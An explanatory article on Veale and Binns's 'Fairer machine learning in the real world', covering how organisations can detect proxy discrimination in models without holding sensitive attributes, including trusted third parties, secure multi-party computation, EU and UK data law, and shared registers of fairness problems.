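# Veale and Binns's "Fairer machine learning in the real world": checking for discrimination without collecting sensitive data

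## The problem the article addressed and its place in fairness research

A machine learning model is a statistical rule that a computer derives from past cases and applies to new ones. Lenders, employers and public agencies use such models to score people. If the past cases reflect unequal treatment, the model tends to reproduce it. Researchers have developed many techniques for finding and correcting this, but nearly all of them require data on which group each person belongs to, and many organisations do not have it. In *Fairer machine learning in the real world*, published in *Big Data & Society*, Veale and Binns (2017) asked what these organisations can do. This account of the article is based on its abstract and published descriptions of it.

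The missing data concern sensitive attributes, which are personal characteristics such as ethnicity, gender, disability or sexuality that raise concerns about discrimination. Leaving these attributes out of a model usually doesn't make it fair, as a small example with a lender shows, though an organisation may believe it does.

### How a model discriminates by proxy

Suppose a lender has records of 1,000 past applicants, 500 from an ethnic majority and 500 from a minority. They live in two postcodes, North and South. Four in five of the majority live in North, and four in five of the minority live in South. The lender's prejudiced loan officers approved 80% of majority applicants and 30% of minority applicants, regardless of postcode.

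The lender now trains a model to imitate the officers. To make the model fair, it first deletes the ethnicity column, but it keeps postcode. The officers approved 350 of the 500 applicants from North and 200 of the 500 from South, so the model learns approval rates of 70% for North and 40% for South. Suppose it approves new applicants at those rates, choosing within each postcode by details unrelated to ethnicity. If the new applicants have the same make-up as the old ones, the model approves 320 of the 500 majority applicants (64%) and 230 of the 500 minority applicants (46%).

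The deletion narrowed the gap from 50 percentage points to 18, but a real lender has many more columns than postcode. With surname, first language and employer as well, the model can recover more of the officers' pattern. This is discrimination by proxy, which means treating a group unequally through other data that correlate with membership of it. Veale and Binns give the example of redlining, the old American practice in which lenders refused to lend in whole neighbourhoods, often Black ones.

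Deleting the ethnicity data left much of the discrimination in place and made the lender unable to detect it. The lender can still calculate approval rates by postcode, which are 70% and 40%, but it can no longer calculate the rates by ethnicity, which are 64% and 46%. Reading the model's rule does not help either, because two neighbours with the same finances get the same answer whatever their ethnicity.

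Researchers do not dispute any of this. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) treats removing sensitive attributes as ineffective against bias and cites work going back to 2016. *Some HCI Priorities for GDPR-Compliant Machine Learning* (Veale, Binns and Van Kleek, 2018) likewise noted that biases connected with such attributes have repeatedly been shown to appear in models trained without them.

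To measure the gap, the simplest standard is demographic parity, the condition that a model gives a certain outcome at the same rate in each group. Exact equality is rare, so researchers often use a looser version, the p% rule. If the two groups' approval rates are r₁ and r₂, the lower rate divided by the higher must come to at least p/100:

$$\frac{\min(r_1, r_2)}{\max(r_1, r_2)} \ge \frac{p}{100}$$

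When p = 100, this is demographic parity. p is often set to 80, following a rule of thumb that US federal agencies adopted in 1978 for judging hiring procedures. The officers in the example score 30/80, or 37.5%. The model scores 46/64, or about 72%, which fails the 80% rule but would pass a 70% rule. The lender doesn't have the ethnicity column, so it can't calculate either ratio.

A low score does not prove a breach of the law, because a neutral-looking rule that puts a protected group at a disadvantage is indirect discrimination only if it lacks sufficient justification (disparate impact is a similar concept in US law). A lender might argue that postcode predicts who repays. This lender would struggle to make that argument, since its model learned from prejudiced officers' decisions and not from repayments. But the question of justification only comes up once somebody has seen the gap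 between groups.

### The argument and the three proposals

Veale and Binns write that organisations might not hold sensitive attributes "for legal, institutional or commercial reasons". They add that an organisation may also lack the skill and capacity to spot fairness problems that arise from a whole social and technical system, of which the model is one part. For instance, a bank could have all the customer data it wanted and still miss that its staff override the model's refusals more readily for some customers than for others, because the training data would not show this.

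Much technical work on fairness uses constrained optimisation to find the model that makes the fewest errors among all those that satisfy a constraint, such as the 80% rule. The mathematics is sound, but researchers can use it only after somebody has supplied the group labels, picked the groups that matter and settled on the right constraint, which are the hard parts in a real organisation. Veale and Binns therefore hold that fairness problems in practice are "institutionally and contextually grounded". They want researchers to develop the tools in the messy settings where people will use them, and warn of real harm in the near term if they do not.

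Veale and Binns were responding to research from two communities. The first, discrimination-aware data mining, began around 2008 among computer scientists who searched records of decisions for discriminatory patterns and looked for ways to train models that would not repeat them. The second, fairness, accountability and transparency in machine learning, formed around a series of workshops that began in 2014. Veale and Binns call computational fairness tools useful but object to the imagined situations for which researchers had designed them.

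Veale and Binns make three proposals. Trusted third parties, separate from the model's owner, could hold the sensitive attributes and use them to test or correct the model while protecting privacy. Organisations could use online platforms to record and share what they have learned about fairness problems in practice. They could also form hypotheses about where discrimination may lie by exploring their data with unsupervised learning, which finds structure such as clusters in unlabelled data, and with algorithms that describe a model's behaviour in a form people can read.

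The platforms address the shortage of knowledge, while the other two proposals mainly address the shortage of data. *Three approaches to mitigating hidden bias in machine learning*, a short summary by the campaigning charity Privacy International, says the exploratory approach is meant for cases where data on protected characteristics are difficult to obtain, such as systems that judge people using environmental sensors. Even this approach requires some sensitive data. It produces a hypothesis "for further selective testing", as the article's abstract puts it, and testing whether a badly treated cluster consists mostly of disabled people requires finding out which of its members are disabled.

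### What practitioners can get hold of

The whole argument rests on a factual premise, that organisations lack the data. Two studies of people who build these systems bear on it.

Holstein, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Improving Fairness in Machine Learning Systems*, interviewed 35 practitioners on 25 product teams at 10 major companies, and then surveyed 267 people who worked on machine learning products. To identify needs that no existing tool met, they asked interviewees to recall a time when they had found a fairness problem and to imagine an oracle that could have answered any question at that moment. One such need arose because published methods typically required sensitive attributes for each individual, while the teams frequently had them only at a coarser level. A majority of survey respondents said that tools for auditing fairness without individual-level demographics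 would be at least "very" useful.

The sample is skewed because the researchers approached teams whose products had already drawn bad press and asked contacts to pass the invitation on. Many people declined because they feared their company's name would leak. Those who took part had probably thought about fairness more than their peers at other companies, so lack of interest alone is unlikely to explain the shortage of data in their teams.

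In *What We Can't Measure, We Can't Understand*, Andrus, Spitzer and colleagues (2021) studied the shortage of demographic data itself. They interviewed 38 practitioners from 26 organisations; 34 worked for profit-making technology companies, and about 80% worked in the United States. Almost all described access to demographic data as a significant barrier to using fairness techniques. Virtually every company that gathered its own data had gender and age, and frequently used them to look for bias. But few practitioners had data on race outside employment, healthcare and the occasional financial service, so most did not try to check for racial bias. One interviewee, who worked on social media, said that people ask "Where's race?" every time such an assessment is done.

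Veale and Binns's abstract lists gender, ethnicity, sexuality and disability as attributes that an organisation might not hold. Judging by Andrus and colleagues' interviews, gender does not belong on that list, at least for firms that deal with consumers directly. The missing data is mostly about ethnicity, and presumably about sexuality and disability too, though Andrus and colleagues report less about those.

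The interviews also gave details of the "legal, institutional or commercial reasons". Few participants thought European data protection law prohibited collection outright, but many said that the general practice was to avoid the risk of collecting data on a large scale. Institutionally, legal and policy teams reviewed requests for new data, asking whether the need to measure bias outweighed users' privacy concerns, and some requests went no further. Commercially, outside consultants and companies that sold software to other businesses had very little sensitive data of any kind, because the software scored their clients' customers. Companies also disapproved of guessing people's race, partly because customers who asked for a copy of their data might discover the guess.

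Both studies are now old, and neither covers small firms or public bodies in much detail. On 3 December 2025, the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology published *The Fairness Innovation Challenge*, a report on four projects that shared more than £465,000 in grants to find and reduce bias in AI systems. It concludes that organisations still struggle to get the demographic data they need because of worries about public trust, regulatory compliance and data quality. The department cites its own 2023 report for the details of those obstacles, so its conclusion is more a judgement that the position had not changed than a new measurement.

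In one of the four projects, Coefficient Systems, a company working on recruitment, tested for bias without real data. It generated 768 nearly identical CVs, gave them names from four ethnic groups, and had nine large language models rank them. It found racial and gender bias. The method works because the testers invented the applicants and so knew each one's group. The same test would show the lender in the example how its model responds to a surname, but not how many actual minority applicants the lender had turned down.

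Later researchers have used Veale and Binns's article in two ways, and Andrus and colleagues do both in one introduction. They cite it, alongside Holstein and colleagues, as evidence that demographic data can be extremely hard to procure, and later as a source for the idea of third-party auditors, one of several proposals to make the use of such data more private and less centralised. Veale and Binns soon returned to their article's other two proposals in a 2018 paper with Max Van Kleek. The three asked designers of user interfaces to build tools for "exploratory fairness analysis" and discussed a shared knowledge base of known risks in data, which they thought "promising, but daunting".

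### What the law allows

The main legal obstacle in Europe is Article 9 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018. It prohibits the processing of special category data unless an exception applies. These data cover racial or ethnic origin, political opinions, religious or philosophical beliefs, trade union membership, genetic data, biometric data used to identify a person, health, and sex life or sexual orientation. Veale and colleagues pointed out that age and sex are not on the list, which matches the data the American interviewees had and lacked. An organisation cannot justify processing special category data by its own legitimate interests, although it can do so for ordinary personal data. It will usually need each person's explicit consent to that particular use.

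Inferring sensitive data instead of collecting it does not avoid the rule on special category data. In *Proxy Fairness under the European Data Protection Regulation and the AI Act*, Papageorgiou (2024) examined methods that infer a person's ethnicity from details such as surname and address, then test the model against the inferred groups. She argues that the inferred ethnicity is special category data even when it is wrong. On her reading of the European Court of Justice, even a postcode can become special category data once it is combined with other data to reveal ethnicity. Some scholars would classify the data this way only where the inference is reliable, and she notes that the reported accuracy of such methods often does not hold across groups.

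For years the EU had no exception specifically for bias detection. *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021) explained that providers can hardly detect indirect discrimination without knowing the protected characteristics of the people affected, but the GDPR restricts their use of that information. Article 10(5) of the 2024 AI Act introduced a limited exception. It allowed the provider of a high-risk system, roughly the company that develops it or puts it on the market, to process special category data where this was strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. High-risk systems are those that can seriously endanger health, safety or fundamental rights, and the European Commission's *AI Act* page gives credit scoring for loans as an example. A lender that built its own scoring model would therefore have qualified, but one that bought a model would not, because it was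 only a deployer, the Act's word for an organisation that uses a system. As *It's complicated* (2025) stressed, the exception also did not cover systems outside the high-risk class.

Article 10(5) never applied, because the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the "Digital Omnibus on AI", replaced it with Article 4a six days before it was due to take effect on 2 August 2026. Article 4a keeps the exception for providers of high-risk systems and extends it to their deployers and to the providers and deployers of all other AI systems and models. The legislators reasoned that deployers can cause bias too, and that bias can arise outside the high-risk class, for example in tools that score applications for public permits. Article 4a has been usable since 27 July 2026, but the duty on providers of systems such as credit scoring to examine their data for bias starts only on 2 December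 2027, so they have more than a year to prepare with lawful access to sensitive data.

The test of strict necessity survived. The EU's data protection authorities had asked for this in a joint opinion of 20 January 2026, as the National Law Review reported. Six conditions come on top of it. The organisation must:

- be unable to detect and correct the bias effectively with other data, including synthetic or anonymised data;
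- put technical limits on re-use and apply state-of-the-art security, including pseudonymisation;
- control and document access, so that only authorised people bound to confidentiality see the data;
- keep the data from all other parties;
- delete the data once it has corrected the bias, or when the retention period ends if that comes first;
- record why it needed special category data and why other data would not do.

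Under the first of these conditions, a lender that wants to ask applicants for their ethnicity must first explain why a method without ethnicity would fail. This gives methods that need no group labels a legal importance they did not have in 2017. The duty to delete the data can conflict with monitoring. The Open University, another of the grant holders in DSIT's programme, found that an organisation has to check fairness continuously, because it varies over time and between groups of students. A lender that deletes its ethnicity data after one correction may have to collect them again when the model drifts. The lender also cannot use the data for anything else. *On Algorithmic Fairness and the EU Regulations* (2024) considers a recruiter who gathers sensitive data to correct a bias and then uses them for other purposes, and finds that this breaches both the AI Act and the GDPR.

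The UK kept Article 9 in its own law when it left the EU, and has no counterpart to the AI Act. However, Schedule 1 of its Data Protection Act 2018, which predates the AI Act, lets organisations process data on ethnicity, religion or belief, health and sexual orientation when they need it to monitor equality of opportunity or treatment, provided they do not use it to make decisions about a particular person.

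"Cannot be collected" is no longer accurate as a general statement of EU or UK law. It was already too strong for the UK in 2018, and explicit consent was always a possibility in both. Veale and Binns's milder claim, that organisations might not have the data, still holds. Even where the law permits collection, somebody has to ask the applicants, who may refuse or distrust the reason given. The part of Article 4a that covers deployers and ordinary systems also expressly creates no obligation to look for bias. The institutional and commercial reasons for not collecting the data are as strong as they were.

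The GDPR may also change. The European Commission has proposed separate amendments to it, and the member states agreed their position on them on 21 October 2026, according to Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*. The amendments were still a proposal in mid-November, when Turki (2026), in *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover*, reported on trade union researchers' objections to them.

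The ban on access by other parties is the most awkward of the six conditions for Veale and Binns's programme. An organisation that collects ethnicity data under Article 4a may not pass them to anyone else, including a trusted third party.

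## Having a third party hold the sensitive data

The ban in Article 4a does not rule out using a trusted third party, because people can give their data to the third party directly. For example, a third party can ask a lender's applicants for their ethnicity, or may already have it for another reason, so the lender never holds it. The third party still needs its own legal ground, such as explicit consent.

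*AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (Wang, Yin and colleagues, 2025), a survey of methods for incomplete data, credits the idea to Veale and Binns and describes three versions of it. The third party can test the model, advise the owner about its data, or alter the data before the owner trains on them.

### Testing, advising and preparing data

To have a model tested, its owner sends the third party a list of people with the model's decision on each, and the third party matches the list to its own records. Suppose a lender sends 1,000 decisions. The third party finds 600 people in group A, of whom the model accepted 300, and 400 in group B, of whom it accepted 120. The acceptance rates are 50% and 30%. Dividing the lower rate by the higher gives 0.6, which fails the 80% rule. The third party reports only the 0.6 to the lender.

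The lender now knows it has a problem, but not which group is worse off or which column is responsible. It can drop a column such as postcode and send the new decisions to the third party to see whether the ratio rises. But repeated answers can reveal the sensitive data. Suppose the lender resubmits the original list with one refusal changed to an acceptance. The ratio rises to 0.605 if that person is in group B and falls to 0.598 if she is in group A, so the lender learns whether she belongs to the less accepted group. To prevent this, the third party has to round its answers, add random noise to them or limit the number of questions.

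The lender also can't check the records behind the ratio. Wang and colleagues point out that estimates from voluntary data are accurate only if most people respond, and some people distrust third parties or fear a leak. Suppose half of the 280 people the model refused in group B decline to state their ethnicity, while everybody else answers. The third party then sees 120 acceptances among 260 people, a rate of 46%, and reports a ratio of 0.92. If instead the records put a random quarter of each group in the other group, the ratio would be 0.79. Random mislabelling pulls the two rates together, which makes the lender look fairer than it is, while non-response can distort the ratio in either direction.

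A third party that advises holds all the variables and tells the owner how they correlate. In Wang and colleagues' example, it reports that race correlates with zip code at 0.8, where 1 would be a perfect match. (For the two postcodes in the earlier lending example, the figure is 0.6.) The owner can then drop the column or replace it with something less revealing before building a model. But the correlations describe the data, not the model's decisions, so an owner that has only the correlations cannot tell whether its model treats the groups equally. A column that correlates at 0.8 may have almost no effect on the finished model's decisions, and ten weakly correlated columns can together reveal ethnicity quite well.

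The third party needs the most trust when it prepares the data. It sees every variable, anonymises the records, reduces the bias in them and returns them for training. In some proposals it also trains the model. The owner needs no expertise in fairness, which suits the organisations that Veale and Binns had in mind, but it cannot tell which changes removed bias and which destroyed useful information. If the third party altered the columns themselves, every new loan applicant's data must be altered in the same way, so the owner continues to need the third party in its daily business. Wang and colleagues think complex corrections become impractical when the owner cannot verify or debug the sensitive attributes. They also mention the legal and administrative costs, and the risk that the third party protects the data less well than the owner would.

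The concrete example in their survey is the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which provides data and infrastructure for auditing face recognition systems. They list it under data preparation, but it fits testing better. An auditor with its own test data also avoids the hardest step, which is matching a company's customers to their ethnicity.

### Replacing the third party with cryptography

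A year after the original article, Veale co-wrote a paper criticizing the idea, *Blind Justice* (Kilbertus, Gascón and colleagues, 2018). It accepted that a highly trusted third party may work well in some cases, but raised two objections. First, people must disclose their sensitive attributes to the third party, and may worry about hackers even if they trust it. Second, the model's owner must disclose the model, which may be a trade secret. The second objection is weaker if the owner sends only decisions, though the third party then has to trust that they came from the model in use.

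They proposed secure multi-party computation, cryptography that lets parties compute a joint result without showing each other their inputs. The two parties are the model's owner and a regulator. The method starts with secret sharing. In a small example, the model's owner is a lender, and three applicants have secret values of 1, 0 and 1, where 1 means membership of group B. All sums are modulo 100, so only the last two digits count. Each applicant splits her value into two random-looking shares that add up to it, and sends one to the lender and the other to the regulator.

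| | Secret value | Lender's share | Regulator's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicant 1 | 1 | 64 | 37 |
| Applicant 2 | 0 | 88 | 12 |
| Applicant 3 | 1 | 11 | 90 |
| Total, modulo 100 | 2 | 63 | 39 |

The lender's shares add up to 163, or 63 after dropping the hundreds, and the regulator's add up to 139, or 39. They combine these totals to get 102, or 2. Both now know that two applicants belong to group B, but not which two. Neither can learn a secret from a single share. For example, the lender's 64 would go with 37 if the secret were 1 and with 36 if it were 0, and both are equally likely.

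The real protocol works modulo 2⁶⁴. Adding shared values is easy and multiplying them is manageable, but division is so slow that Kilbertus and colleagues avoided it. The p% rule contains a division, so they used an approximation from earlier research. For a model that accepts everyone with a score above zero, it requires that

$$\left|\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(z_i-\bar z)\,s_i\right|\le c$$

Here n is the number of people, zᵢ is 1 if person i belongs to the group and 0 otherwise, z̄ is the average of the zᵢ, sᵢ is the person's score, and c sets how strict the test is. If one group tends to score higher, the sum moves away from zero. The test uses scores rather than acceptances, so dividing every score by ten makes the left-hand side ten times smaller without changing who is accepted. One of the three training methods that Kilbertus and colleagues tried met the condition this way, by shrinking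 the model's weights.

They designed the protocol for three tasks. For certification, the regulator receives people's ordinary data, the lender keeps its model to itself, and each holds one share of every sensitive attribute. The two then jointly compute whether the model meets the condition. If it does, the regulator gets a cryptographic fingerprint that cannot be used to reconstruct the model. For training, people send their ordinary data to the lender instead, and the lender and regulator jointly fit a model that meets the condition.

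Verification is meant to catch a lender that has one model certified and then uses another. A rejected applicant can ask the regulator to check. The two parties confirm that the model the lender supplies matches the fingerprint, then run it on her data to see whether it rejects her too. This catches the lender only if somebody challenges a decision on which the two models differ.

Kilbertus and colleagues timed the method on five real datasets, the smallest with 512 training records and the largest with 65,536. Certification took less than a second on each. Training took between 1 and 111 minutes on a laptop, excluding some one-off preparation. That is several orders of magnitude slower than ordinary training, but fast enough for a model that a lender rebuilds once a month.

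In separate runs without encryption, and with more precise arithmetic than the encrypted protocol can use, accuracy stayed within 4% of a standard method on these datasets and a synthetic one. But their conclusion that losses were minor excluded the COMPAS dataset, which is used to predict reoffending. It had seven sensitive attributes, one of which applied to only 10 people in the training data. When they imposed the condition on all seven at once, the model tended to give everybody a negative prediction, which treats all groups equally but makes the model useless.

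The privacy guarantee holds only if the lender and the regulator do not collude, since anyone with both shares can add them up. Both must also follow the protocol, though the guarantee still holds if they try to learn what they can from the messages they receive.

Cryptographers call such a protocol secure if an attacker gains no more from it than in an ideal world where a trusted third party collects the inputs and returns only the output, as *Privacy-Preserving Race/Ethnicity Estimation for Algorithmic Bias Measurement in the U.S* (2024) explains. The cryptography therefore removes the need to trust somebody with the data, but it doesn't solve problems that would exist even with a perfectly honest third party. If applicants give false answers or none, the result is still wrong. A lender that can run the calculation twice can still change one refusal to an approval and infer that applicant's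 group from which way the ratio moves.

### Company systems

The professional network LinkedIn now uses a two-party protocol to check its ranking systems for racial bias. Osoba, He and colleagues (2026), in *Productionized Fairness Measurement Under Privacy Constraints*, report that only about 6% of its US members have stated their race or ethnicity in a voluntary survey. LinkedIn therefore estimates probabilities from surnames and zip codes, using census tables. A member with a 70% probability of being Black and a 20% probability of being white counts as 0.7 of a person in one group's average and 0.2 of a person in the other's. If pᵢⱼ is the probability that member i belongs to group j, and vᵢ is the outcome under test for that member, the average for group j is

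$$\mu_j=\frac{\sum_i p_{ij}\,v_i}{\sum_i p_{ij}}$$

LinkedIn's responsible AI team holds the probabilities and the product team holds the outcomes. The product team encrypts its outcomes so that others can add and multiply them without reading them. The responsible AI team uses these to compute the top and bottom of the fraction, and multiplies both by the same random number before sending them back. For example, the lender's figures for group B, 120 and 400, might become 840 and 2,800. The product team decrypts them, divides and gets 30%, but does not learn how many people the figure is based on. LinkedIn also randomly changes about 5% of the answers that members gave about themselves, so that nobody can be certain of any one answer, and deletes the individual records after each run.

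Osoba and colleagues found low bias in both systems they give results for, one that ranks members and one that recommends items to them. The finding is weaker than it sounds, because they counted bias as low if the groups' confidence intervals overlapped, and two intervals can overlap even when the difference between the groups is statistically significant.

The people tested may also not be typical. For the recommendation system, every group's ranking quality was below 80% of the figure for the whole test dataset. Osoba and colleagues think the most likely cause is geography, because the estimates work only for the United States and privacy laws in some states exclude their residents from the test.

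LinkedIn's system shows that the computation is practical in a large company. But both teams work for LinkedIn, so there is no third party in Veale and Binns's sense, and members have to trust the company to keep the two teams apart.

Airbnb and Meta come closer to the original proposal. According to Osoba and colleagues, both bring in outside organisations to help with the computation. Airbnb measures racial gaps in booking acceptance, and Meta measures fairness in ad delivery. Apple offers digital identity cards together with the US state authorities that issue them. Partnership on AI's *Eyes Off My Data* mentions mechanisms to help Apple and those authorities spot bias against people adding a card to their phones. All four are large American technology companies, and an organisation without cryptographers would have to buy the service.

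### Whom the public would trust

Nobody in the UK was selling this service when the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI), a government body, looked into it. CDEI's *Improving responsible access to demographic data to address bias* (2023) describes a "demographic data intermediary" as an entity that connects people willing to share demographic data with organisations that need it. CDEI suggested that none had appeared because demand was unclear, the risks needed careful management and nobody wanted to go first. It expected direct collection to remain the best option for many organisations in the short term.

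Little appears to have changed since then. The UK government's *Data intermediaries* (2025) summarises 59 responses to a call for evidence about all kinds of intermediaries, not just those for bias testing. Respondents complained of public mistrust, unclear law, a lack of funding and weak commercial reasons for companies to share data. In December 2025 DSIT still described intermediaries as potentially useful. It described none of the four projects it had funded as using one, and two of them made synthetic data instead.

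Public opinion seems less of an obstacle than those respondents suggest. CDEI's *Demographic Data Study* surveyed 4,046 UK adults between 12 December 2022 and 3 January 2023. About 65% said they would be comfortable giving demographic data to a third party so that organisations could check their services for fairness, and 10% would be uncomfortable. Only 36% were comfortable with an organisation predicting their characteristics from data it already held.

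The main part of the survey was a conjoint experiment. Each respondent saw five pairs of scenarios and chose one from each pair. The scenarios varied at random in the type of data, the purpose, the third party, the degree of privacy and who controlled the data. The analysis estimates how much each detail changed the chance that people chose a scenario, averaged over the other details.

Compared with a large technology company, a national statistics agency raised that chance by 13 percentage points and a university by 12. Regulators, charities and consumer rights organisations each raised it by 10 or 11. The differences among these five are small, and the study's table of estimates does not support the claim in its text that consumer rights organisations rank first. Technology start-ups added 6 or 7 points. A national statistics agency is a realistic candidate, since Statistics Netherlands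 supplied the sensitive data for an audit of Dutch student grants.

The purpose mattered about as much. Respondents were most willing to help an NHS hospital test a diagnostic tool, and no more willing to help a bank test its lending than a car insurer test its prices. They were least willing to share their sexuality, followed by their socio-economic status and disability. This is awkward because sexuality and disability are among the attributes that Veale and Binns thought an organisation might not hold.

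Respondents were answering about imaginary cases, and the analysis left out the 18% of responses to the choices that were "don't know". People may also say yes to a pollster and then ignore the form. LinkedIn's 6% doesn't directly test the 65%, because it comes from another country and from a company asking on its own behalf, but it is a reason not to treat the 65% as a forecast of how many would respond.

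### Harms that secrecy does not prevent

Andrus and Villeneuve (2022) argue in *Demographic-Reliant Algorithmic Fairness* that collecting more data can hurt the groups it is supposed to help. By their argument, a third party could do harm even if people trusted it and it kept their data secret. They do not oppose all collection. They describe how US states and localities often left race out of their early COVID-19 records, which hid how vulnerable Black, Indigenous and Latino communities were.

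Some of the harm comes from how the categories are drawn. Suppose that group B in the lender's test consists of two communities of 200 people each, and that the model accepted 90 people from one (45%) and 30 from the other (15%). The ratio is 0.6 for the whole group but only 0.3 for the worse-off community. The test doesn't show the lower ratio because whoever drew up the categories put both communities in one group. Andrus and Villeneuve note that estimates based on US census categories, the kind LinkedIn uses, cannot separate Asian Americans from Pacific Islanders.

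Data collected for one purpose can also be used for another. In 2019, the US government developed a risk assessment tool that used prisoners' demographic data and criminal histories to help assign them to rehabilitation programmes. In March 2020, it told the Bureau of Prisons to use the tool to decide who could move to home confinement during the pandemic. Data can also harm people who never shared any. US immigration authorities bought mobile phone location data and used them to model the movements of undocumented immigrants, so data about some members of the group exposed others.

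Andrus and Villeneuve accept that anonymisation and encryption protect people against discrimination by someone who learns their attributes, and against some misuse and surveillance. But neither technique gives people a say in how an organisation classifies them, what it uses the data for or what it counts as fair. A company that controls all three can adjust its system until it scores well on the fairness measure the company chose. If a third party holds the data, some of these decisions move out of the company, but the people concerned still don't get to make them.

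They therefore favour data cooperatives, in which members pool their data and govern them together, and data trusts, in which an independent trustee looks after them. Either could also use encryption. CDEI's survey offers limited support for this. People were 3 points less likely to choose a scenario when a group of ordinary citizens had control than when the organisation under test did, and 8 points more likely when they alone had control. A panel of strangers differs from a cooperative run by one's own community, so the result is not conclusive. But if each person decides on each use, many may refuse, and the test would then have the same problem of low response that spoiled the lender's ratio.

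Andrus and Villeneuve concede that cooperatives and trusts are unlikely to form unless outside pressure forces companies to deal with discrimination. The EU's AI Act will require only the providers of high-risk systems to examine data for bias.

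## Sharing knowledge of fairness problems between organisations

An organisation can hold everybody's sensitive attributes and still miss a fairness problem if it doesn't know which groups to compare. King's College London, another grant holder in DSIT's programme, studied a model that predicts cardiac arrest in hospital patients. The team analysed more than 10,000 records and found that the model performed worse for patients with short records, including some emergency admissions. A hospital that compared only men with women, or one ethnic group with another, might never have noticed. Another hospital could check for the same problem fairly easily if somebody told it to.

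Complete data also would not settle which variables a model may use. Meuwese, Parie and Voogt (2024), in *Hoe ‘algoprudentie’ kan bijdragen aan een verantwoorde inzet van machine learning-algoritmes*, point out that every characteristic correlates to some degree with a protected one. Statistics can measure this correlation, but somebody still has to decide how strong it can be before a variable is unacceptable.

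Veale and Binns's second proposal was online platforms where organisations could record, share and look up this kind of practical knowledge. Privacy International describes two ways to run one. It could be fairly open and rely on trust, like Wikipedia, or a gatekeeper such as an NGO or sectoral regulator could control it and verify what goes in.

An open platform can grow quickly and cover sectors that no regulator oversees. But its readers can't easily tell a careful test from a guess or a software company's attack on a competitor, and an organisation that posts under its own name publicly admits to the problem. A gatekeeper can check the evidence and publish the finding without naming the organisation. This will be slower, and how well it works depends heavily on who the gatekeeper is. For example, a bank may not want to report its own discrimination to the regulator that can fine it.

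### What an entry would contain

Suppose a lender's model uses the time that applicants take to fill in the online form, because the lender believes that fraudsters pause while they copy somebody else's details. An employee who uses a screen reader, software that reads a page aloud, points out that the form takes her twice as long as it takes her colleagues. The lender investigates and writes this entry:

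| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Sector | Consumer loans, UK, online applications only |
| Variable | Minutes taken to complete the form |
| Suspected mechanism | Assistive software slows some disabled applicants down, and the model gives slow applicants lower scores |
| Test | 1,000 applicants answered a voluntary question about disability. The model approved 90 of the 200 disabled applicants (45%) and 504 of the 800 others (63%), a ratio of 0.71 |
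| Change | The lender retrained the model without the variable. On the same applicants, the rates were 54% and 62%, a ratio of 0.87 |
| Still unknown | Whether people who did not answer are affected in the same way, what causes the remaining gap, and whether fraud will rise |

A second lender that finds this entry can start without any data on disability. It first checks whether its model uses completion time, perhaps hidden inside a fraud score bought from another company. It can then time somebody filling in its form with a screen reader. Finally, it can retrain the model without the variable and count the decisions that change. If three in 10,000 change, the variable hardly matters, but if 400 do, the lender has a good reason to ask applicants about disability and knows what to test for.

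The entry could also mislead the second lender. Suppose many applicants in its country are recent immigrants and the form comes only in the national language. The slow applicants may then be mostly immigrants. The lender tests for disability discrimination, finds little and keeps a variable that puts an ethnic minority at a disadvantage. Or it could make the opposite mistake, deleting the variable and not looking for other problems, although the model may also penalise disabled people for gaps in employment.

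A finding about a model may not even apply to other uses of the same model. When Coefficient Systems tested how language models rank CVs, one model tended to favour women for a job in human resources and men for a job as a senior software engineer. If an entry said only that the model favours women, a company hiring engineers would correct in the wrong direction. The fields for sector and test therefore matter as much as the finding. A search that returns no entries is very weak evidence that a model is fair, since most organisations have never checked for fairness problems.

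### The AI Incident Database

The AI Incident Database is close to the open form. Anyone can submit a case in which an AI system caused harm, but editors decide what goes in. Sean McGregor began work on it in late 2018. He took the idea from aviation, which studies its accidents to avoid repeating them (McGregor 2026, *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*).

According to *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026), the numbering had reached Incident 1618 by the end of July 2026. The editors had added 148 incidents in three months, but few of them would help the lender. The largest group, with 27 incidents, was scams and impersonation. Eight came under public-sector power and civil rights, and five under economic, employment, pricing and profiling harms. Even these 13 included a case about petrol prices. Another was an allegation that Meta's AI-assisted layoffs disproportionately selected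 employees on protected leave, which could be a useful warning to other employers.

These numbers don't show how common each harm is. Atherton, the lead editor, warns that they partly reflect what the editors chose to research. The batch contains a cluster of incidents from Kosovo because he went back through local coverage there. Open submission has also not produced many regular contributors. The AI Incident Database's *About* page lists 902 new incidents from Atherton, 156 from anonymous contributors and 93 from the next named person.

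Much of the material comes from published reporting, so the database mostly covers harms that somebody outside the company has noticed. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker* classifies only 2% of the database's incidents as occurring before deployment. Problems that a team found and fixed before release are therefore almost absent, although other teams could learn a lot from them. Outsiders also rarely know which variable caused a problem. McGregor thinks companies are often best placed to understand why their systems failed.

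The database lists system architects and product developers among its users. McGregor writes that its work has helped thousands of researchers, educators and engineers build safer systems, and that the OECD drew on it for a common framework for reporting incidents. This is decent evidence that the database has influenced researchers and policymakers, but weaker evidence that product teams use it, because he gives no example of a team that changed a model after reading an entry.

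### Published opinions and government registers

Algorithm Audit, a Dutch foundation, is closer to the form with a gatekeeper. It convenes committees of experts and stakeholders, who write reasoned opinions on particular algorithms. The foundation calls the results "algoprudence", by analogy with jurisprudence. The opinions are not binding, but other organisations can consult them as lawyers consult earlier cases.

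*Risicoprofilering heronderzoek bijstandsuitkering* (El Aazani, Dechesne and colleagues, 2023) is a committee's opinion on a model that the city of Rotterdam used between 2017 and 2021 to choose which welfare recipients to re-examine. The committee assessed 17 variables. It accepted six, including age and missed appointments, and rejected 11, including postcode, low literacy, ADHD and visits to a psychologist. It regarded postcode and low literacy as proxies for a person's origin, and officials' scores for "assertiveness" as too subjective. It considered data on work experience in particular sectors unreliable because the job market changes from year to year.

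The reasons are more useful to another city than the list. The committee accepted that low literacy is relevant, because people who struggle to read may make more mistakes in their applications. It would have been more willing to allow its use if Rotterdam had re-examined people mainly to help them, but it assumed that re-examinations were strict and stressful checks. A city that does offer help can see that the objection may not apply to it. The lender's entry would benefit from a similar field for what happens to the people the model selects.

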